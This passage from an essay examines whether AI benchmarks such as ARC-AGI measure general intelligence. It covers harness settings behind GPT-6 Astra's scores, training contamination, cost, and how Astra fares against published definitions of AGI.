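If there are equally many tasks at each difficulty, the three systems in the middle rows solve the same number of tasks and so have the same ordinary average. The original measure distinguishes them, and rates the system that solves only hard tasks as the least general. It also rates the weak system in the first row as perfectly general.

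Dhar and colleagues' version of the formula doesn't work. It gives the same spread to a system that solves only the easy half of the tasks and one that solves only the hard half, and it rates a system that solves every task as the least general. This looks like a mistake in adapting the formula rather than a problem with their wider argument, but it makes their version unsuitable for ranking models.

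The original measure fits a familiar complaint about AI, that a model can help prove a famous conjecture and then miscount the coffee mugs in a picture. Such a model is highly capable, but less general than if it could also count the mugs. However, the result depends on whether the scale of difficulty is based on people or machines. Counting mugs is easy for people, but on a scale based on what is hard for machines, the same model might look perfectly general. Anyone comparing models with people also has to decide which scale to use.

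### The case for something real

Defenders of general intelligence think critics give up on a common cause too easily. Gignac and Szodorai quote the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who thought it "inescapable" that some general feature of the brain, such as how quickly or efficiently its cells work, underlies the correlations. But Jensen also said that g is not a mental process, because one can't find it by studying a single person. The psychologist Mike Anderson proposed that verbal and spatial abilities are separate but depend on the same basic mechanism for processing information, which is faster in some people than in others.

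If there is such a mechanism, one person's abilities should also rise and fall together from day to day. Researchers tested this by giving 101 people nine tests of memory and speed on 100 occasions over six months. After allowing for improvement with practice, they found that each person's scores tended to move together, especially on two kinds of memory test, though less strongly than scores correlate across people. This doesn't identify the mechanism, since a good night's sleep might improve every score, but it does show that the correlations are not just due to some people having had better schooling than others.

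Researchers can test this more directly with models, because they can change one thing about a model and see which scores change. Ilić and Gignac describe an experiment in which researchers built Google's PaLM 2 in four sizes, from about 4 billion to 16 billion parameters, and gave each version 27 benchmark tests. Performance improved with size, though not evenly across the tests. Size was therefore a common cause of better scores on many different tasks, which correlations between unrelated models could not establish.

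But this common cause may not be a general *ability*. Extra parameters might improve some central capacity to reason, or they might give the model room for thousands of separate skills, as Thomson would have expected. Either would raise the scores on all 27 tests. But on a task where none of those skills helped, only a model with the central capacity would have much chance of working out what to do.

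## Whether tests of learning settle the question: ARC-AGI and GPT-6 Astra

François Chollet has been making the ARC-AGI tasks since 2019. They are meant to measure how well a system learns something new, and a large stock of separate skills should not be enough to solve them. They should therefore avoid the problem with tests of skill. AI systems took five years to catch up with the first version and less than six months to catch up with the third.

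### Puzzles with a few examples

ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles on grids of coloured squares. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple puzzle, the first grid of each pair might contain green loops, and the second might show the same grid with every closed loop filled with yellow. The solver should then fill in the closed loops in the new grid and leave any open ones alone. People take about 30 seconds on average.

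The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that each puzzle has its own rule, so that remembering other puzzles should not help, and that each comes with too few examples for a system to learn the rule by statistics alone. The puzzles also avoid language and learnt facts, and depend only on the basic grasp of objects and shapes that Chollet thinks people are born with.

Early language models did poorly on ARC-AGI, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024. Programs built for competitions did better. The 2020 winner solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of operations that people had written, which is what Chollet means by skill that comes from built-in prior knowledge. The best 2024 entry reached 53.5% by briefly retraining a network on each puzzle's examples.

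In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The foundation said that no GPT model had shown such an ability to adapt to new tasks. That seems right, since GPT-4o had also been trained on a great deal of text but had solved almost none of the puzzles. But OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public practice puzzles, and nobody outside the company could tell how much this had helped.

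### Models that knew the format

The second version of ARC-AGI came out in March 2025. Its puzzles look like those in the first version but involve several steps or rules that interact. One puzzle might have a key along the top that shows a shape with one hole in red and a shape with two holes in blue. The solver has to realise that it is a key, count the holes in the shapes below and colour each shape to match. More than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles and took about five minutes on each.

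Progress was faster this time. ARC Prize (2025) reported that the year's competition winner scored 24% with a small network trained on artificial puzzles. Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model at the time, scored 37.6%. The company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% by making it repeatedly check and revise its answers, at nearly forty times the cost per puzzle. By September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reported 92.5% for the company's previous model and 95% for the new one.

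Language models receive ARC-AGI puzzles as grids of numbers. In 2025, ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had written in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. ARC-AGI does use those colours, but nobody had told the model which colours the numbers stood for. It must have seen a lot of ARC-AGI material in training.

The private test puzzles were still secret, so the model can't have memorised the answers, but it could have practised on similar puzzles. A model can invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times. Eventually the private puzzles will resemble something it has practised, and the test will measure skill rather than learning. ARC Prize believes that models have benefited from this sort of practice, whether or not developers intended it, but can't say by how much.

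A second problem is that efficient learning is evidence of general intelligence only if the system can learn many different kinds of things. CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters, is very small by current standards. It begins each puzzle with random weights, trains on that puzzle alone and solves 20% of one set from ARC-AGI-1. It has no earlier experience, so it must be learning from a handful of examples. Yet it can't do anything except these puzzles, and hardly anyone would call it generally intelligent.

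### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. One game, tu93, resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols, but players have to discover this by trying things. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and the later ones combine what the player has learnt so far.

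The foundation tried to prevent the kind of practice that had spoiled the earlier versions. It published only 25 games and kept 110 private, and it made the private ones harder and deliberately different. Two games counted as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate programs. The designers also rejected levels that random key presses would solve too often.

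Scoring depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, the basic formula is

level score = (human baseline ÷ actions taken)².

A level's score is the square of the ratio of baseline actions to the system's actions, so wasted moves lower it sharply. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a system that finishes only the first three can't score above 40%, however efficient it is. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

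The baseline comes from 486 members of the public who played at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among only those who completed it. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is well above what an ordinary person would get.

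The first models tested on the private games did very badly. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. In a trial competition the previous summer, a simple network that learnt which actions changed the picture and then tried those had scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The games were different, so the scores are only loosely comparable, but the best language models seemed worse at exploring than a program with hardly any understanding of what it was doing.

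### Two scores for one model

The low scores were partly due to the test itself. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also still scored below 1%. The foundation attributed the failures to recurring errors in the models' reasoning. But when OpenAI investigated why its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was doing badly, it found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving it only its past moves and brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too.

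OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the reasoning from move to move, and the other, which OpenAI calls compaction, summarized a long record instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

GPT-6 Astra arrived in September, and the foundation tested it both ways on the 55 private games it uses for commercial models. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The other, which it calls a provider adapter, uses OpenAI's own settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

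| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised the foundation, which had expected machines to need far more exploration than people even in games they solved.

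The bottom rows show that Astra did better in the standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. Perhaps it reasoned in the visible notes instead, which the harness keeps. If there was little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, preserving it can't explain why the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. The handling of long records seems a more likely cause.

### Whose score is it?

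TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that an assembled system earned the 99.9% score, whereas OpenAI sells a model. It also notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness and Sol's 7.8%, and that is still a very large improvement.

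Some scores are certainly due to the harness. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built a harness around a few of the public games. On a variant of one game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. People had worked out a strategy that suited some games and put it into the software. Roitblat makes the same complaint about AI in general, that people do the difficult part before the model starts. In an extreme case, the foundation published a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human players' moves.

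OpenAI's settings are different because they contain no information about the games. Chollet made this distinction before Astra's release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses designed for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use, as long as the settings and the cost are reported clearly.

The standard harness doesn't measure the model alone either, because it also determines what the model remembers. If human players had to forget everything after each move except what they had written down, most of them would do much worse, but nobody would conclude that they were slow learners. The 99.9% score is the better measure of whether GPT-6 Astra, as people actually use it, can learn these games. The standard score is useful for comparing models and for measuring how well a model selects what to write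 down, which matters in jobs that run longer than the memory its developer has provided can cover.

The choice between the two scores matters less than it seemed from the headlines, because Astra probably did better than an average person even in the standard harness. If OpenAI's estimate is right, an average person would get about 48% on the public games, and the private games are harder.

Newer results show the same gap. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that by December the updated GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in the standard harness, 81.2%.

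The December competition results are harder to reconcile with the view that a high score is a sign of general intelligence. Entrants have to run their systems offline on limited hardware, so they can't use the most powerful models. The winning team still scored 72.56% on the private set of games, and the winner on ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25%, up from 24% a year earlier. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which ran a compressed open-source model on a single graphics card. It tested guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves and stored the confirmed rules and rejected guesses for later use. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, which Frieder attributes to many separate choices in design and training. Engineers made most of those choices, so their skill explains part of the score, as it did in 2020.

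### What the games leave out

The foundation congratulated OpenAI but declined to call Astra an AGI, mainly because the games are narrow. They all have the same format, their rules never involve chance, and each level has a definite goal, whereas most real problems are messier. Mike Knoop, who founded the organisation with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The psychologist Marcus also thinks the result is impressive but no proof of AGI, and he expects plenty of problems with open-ended tasks in the real world (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

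This objection is stronger than it may look. Dhar and colleagues proved that results on a sample of tasks predict results on other tasks from the same source, and all 135 games come from one studio with one set of design rules. The games are also small computer programs, and current models have had a vast amount of practice with programs. When the foundation let Astra write and run code, Astra treated tu93 as a programming problem. It wrote one program to find a way through the maze, others for the combat rules and the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Even without these tools, it kept its notes in a private shorthand that looked like code.

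Turning a strange game into a familiar kind of problem is what an intelligent player should do, so it would be odd to hold the method against Astra. But we should expect less from Astra when a new problem can't easily be turned into a program. Learning to calm an angry customer, for instance, involves no fixed rules to write down and no explicit signal that a stage is complete. Marcus says the key question is how robust Astra's ability to build such models is, and nobody outside OpenAI yet knows.

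The score counts only moves in the game, so it also leaves out the prior knowledge and training that Chollet's formula takes into account. It would not show whether OpenAI had trained Astra on thousands of similar games or none. The foundation wants to test only systems that nobody has specially prepared, but it relies on developers to disclose any such preparation. OpenAI says its two settings were not aimed at the benchmark, but that statement doesn't cover the training data.

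The score also excludes cost. The best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while human testers earned about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra needed half as many moves as people did but cost about 27 times as much per game. Wang would want to include this cost because limited resources are part of his definition of intelligence.

Finally, the games are supposed to test whether a system can set goals without instructions, but the standard prompt gives it the goal of winning. Astra still has to find out what winning involves, which requires turning a broad goal into particular tasks. This is not evidence of the self-generated values that He and colleagues have in mind.

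### One system, many verdicts

When GPT-6 Astra launched, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society observes that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) interprets Brockman's remark as a claim that people may look back on this moment as the start of a historical period, not as a report that Astra had passed a test for AGI.

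AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. It found evidence on several dimensions of general intelligence, but noted that nobody had tested others directly. It also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. In the same week, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it.

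The table applies the definitions from earlier sections to what was known about GPT-6 Astra.

| Definition or test | What the evidence shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Turing: can pass for a person in conversation | No trial of Astra, but GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 | Not tested; would probably pass |
| Gubrud: can do almost any industrial or military work that needs a mind | Strong at office and computer work, little evidence elsewhere | Not tested |
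| Goertzel and Pennachin: understands and controls itself, and learns to solve unfamiliar problems | Learns unfamiliar games; self-understanding unclear | Partly met |
| OpenAI's Charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | No broad comparison with people at work | Not tested; probably fails |
| Chen and colleagues: breadth and depth comparable to a person's | Stronger than models they already accepted | Meets |
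| Morris and colleagues, Emerging AGI | Much weaker models qualified in 2023 | Meets |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | No comparison with skilled adults on most tasks | Not tested; may meet |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks on ten abilities | No scores; long-term memory is the main doubt | Not tested |
| Burnell and colleagues: at least the human median in ten faculties | No profile | Not tested |
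| Legg and Hutter: achieves goals in many environments | Nobody can compute the score, and there is no pass mark | No verdict possible |
| Chollet: learns any skill a person can, as efficiently | Does so in one kind of game | Partly met |
| Bennett, building on Wang: adapts as generally as a human scientist | Finds new mathematics, but nobody has tested the whole job | Not tested |
| Kriuk: no settings left for people to tune | People still choose its reasoning effort and harness | Fails |
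| He and colleagues: human-level skills, values and architecture | No result on the Tong test | Not tested |
| Subasioglu and Subasioglu: five pillars | They put earlier reasoning models at level 1 at most | Not tested; would probably fail |

Astra clearly meets only the definitions of AGI that weaker models had already met. We don't know whether it meets most of the others because nobody has run the tests. Companies publish scores on benchmarks that their customers and rivals recognise, and these are seldom the tests proposed by people who define AGI.

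The most surprising gap is in the row for OpenAI's own Charter. EconoTimes (2026) notes that the company reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of economically valuable work. OpenAI did report 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which it lists under professional work. These two scores don't show that Astra is better at mathematics than at office work by human standards, because OpenAI compares them only with the scores of other models. Astra's 41.4% was the highest of the AutomationBench scores, but people might score anywhere from 30% to 95% on the same test.

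A test with a human standard gives better evidence. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of GPT-6 Astra, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. One organisation's work is a small sample of the economy, but if the later version fell short in November, the original would probably have fallen short in September.

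If Astra were a leap in general intelligence, meaning a sharp improvement in one general ability, most test scores should have risen. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) compares two indexes that each combine many tests. Astra ranked first among 268 models on Epoch AI's index, but on Artificial Analysis's it scored 61 points, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five fewer than Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's ability to learn unfamiliar games may have improved much more than the abilities the second index measures. Or a better memory may make little difference on that index, because most of its tests supply everything the model needs at once.

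### Caution or a moving standard?

To an outsider, the history of ARC-AGI can look like a series of excuses. Each time a machine passes the test, the foundation says that passing wasn't proof of general intelligence and announces a harder test. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the gap between AI and human intelligence as "definitionally a moving target".

The foundation has a good answer to the charge that it changed its mind, because it said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that beating the test would not prove AGI. It is harder to say whether the foundation has been consistent, because in the spring it presented scores below 1% as a sign of how far models were from human-level intelligence. Bayes' rule implies that if failing the test was evidence against general intelligence, passing it must be evidence in favour.

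But a pass and a failure need not be equally strong evidence. On the easier battery in the Bayes' rule example, a failure cut the probability of general intelligence from 10% to under 2%, while a pass raised it only to 25%. Someone can treat a failure as nearly decisive and a pass as modest evidence without inconsistency. The size of the difference depends on how often systems without general intelligence would pass.

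A sceptic who raises that estimate just because a machine has passed is changing the standard. But other results justify raising it here. Small teams reached 70% or more with weaker models and careful engineering, and a network trained only on the puzzles can solve a fifth of the original ones. These results would reduce the value of a high score even if GPT-6 Astra did not exist. The harness problem also means that the failures in the spring were weaker evidence against the models than they seemed.

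Chollet seems to be following the evidence. Pixel Magazine reports that he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and that he now expects AGI sooner. In December 2024 he wrote that AGI will have arrived when it is no longer possible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Nobody can prove that such tasks don't exist, but if capable people searched for a year and found none, it would be perverse to keep denying that AGI had arrived.

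The next version may not fit Chollet's criterion. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and that it will require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. It may require only the small new ideas that ordinary people have. But if it requires ideas that few people ever have, it will be stricter than Chollet's criterion, and a machine could fail it and still be as generally intelligent as most of us.

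The simplest protection is to set the pass mark in advance. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and said that a system that completed at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Before it releases ARC-AGI-4, the foundation could similarly state how ordinary people did, which harness counts and what score would change its mind.
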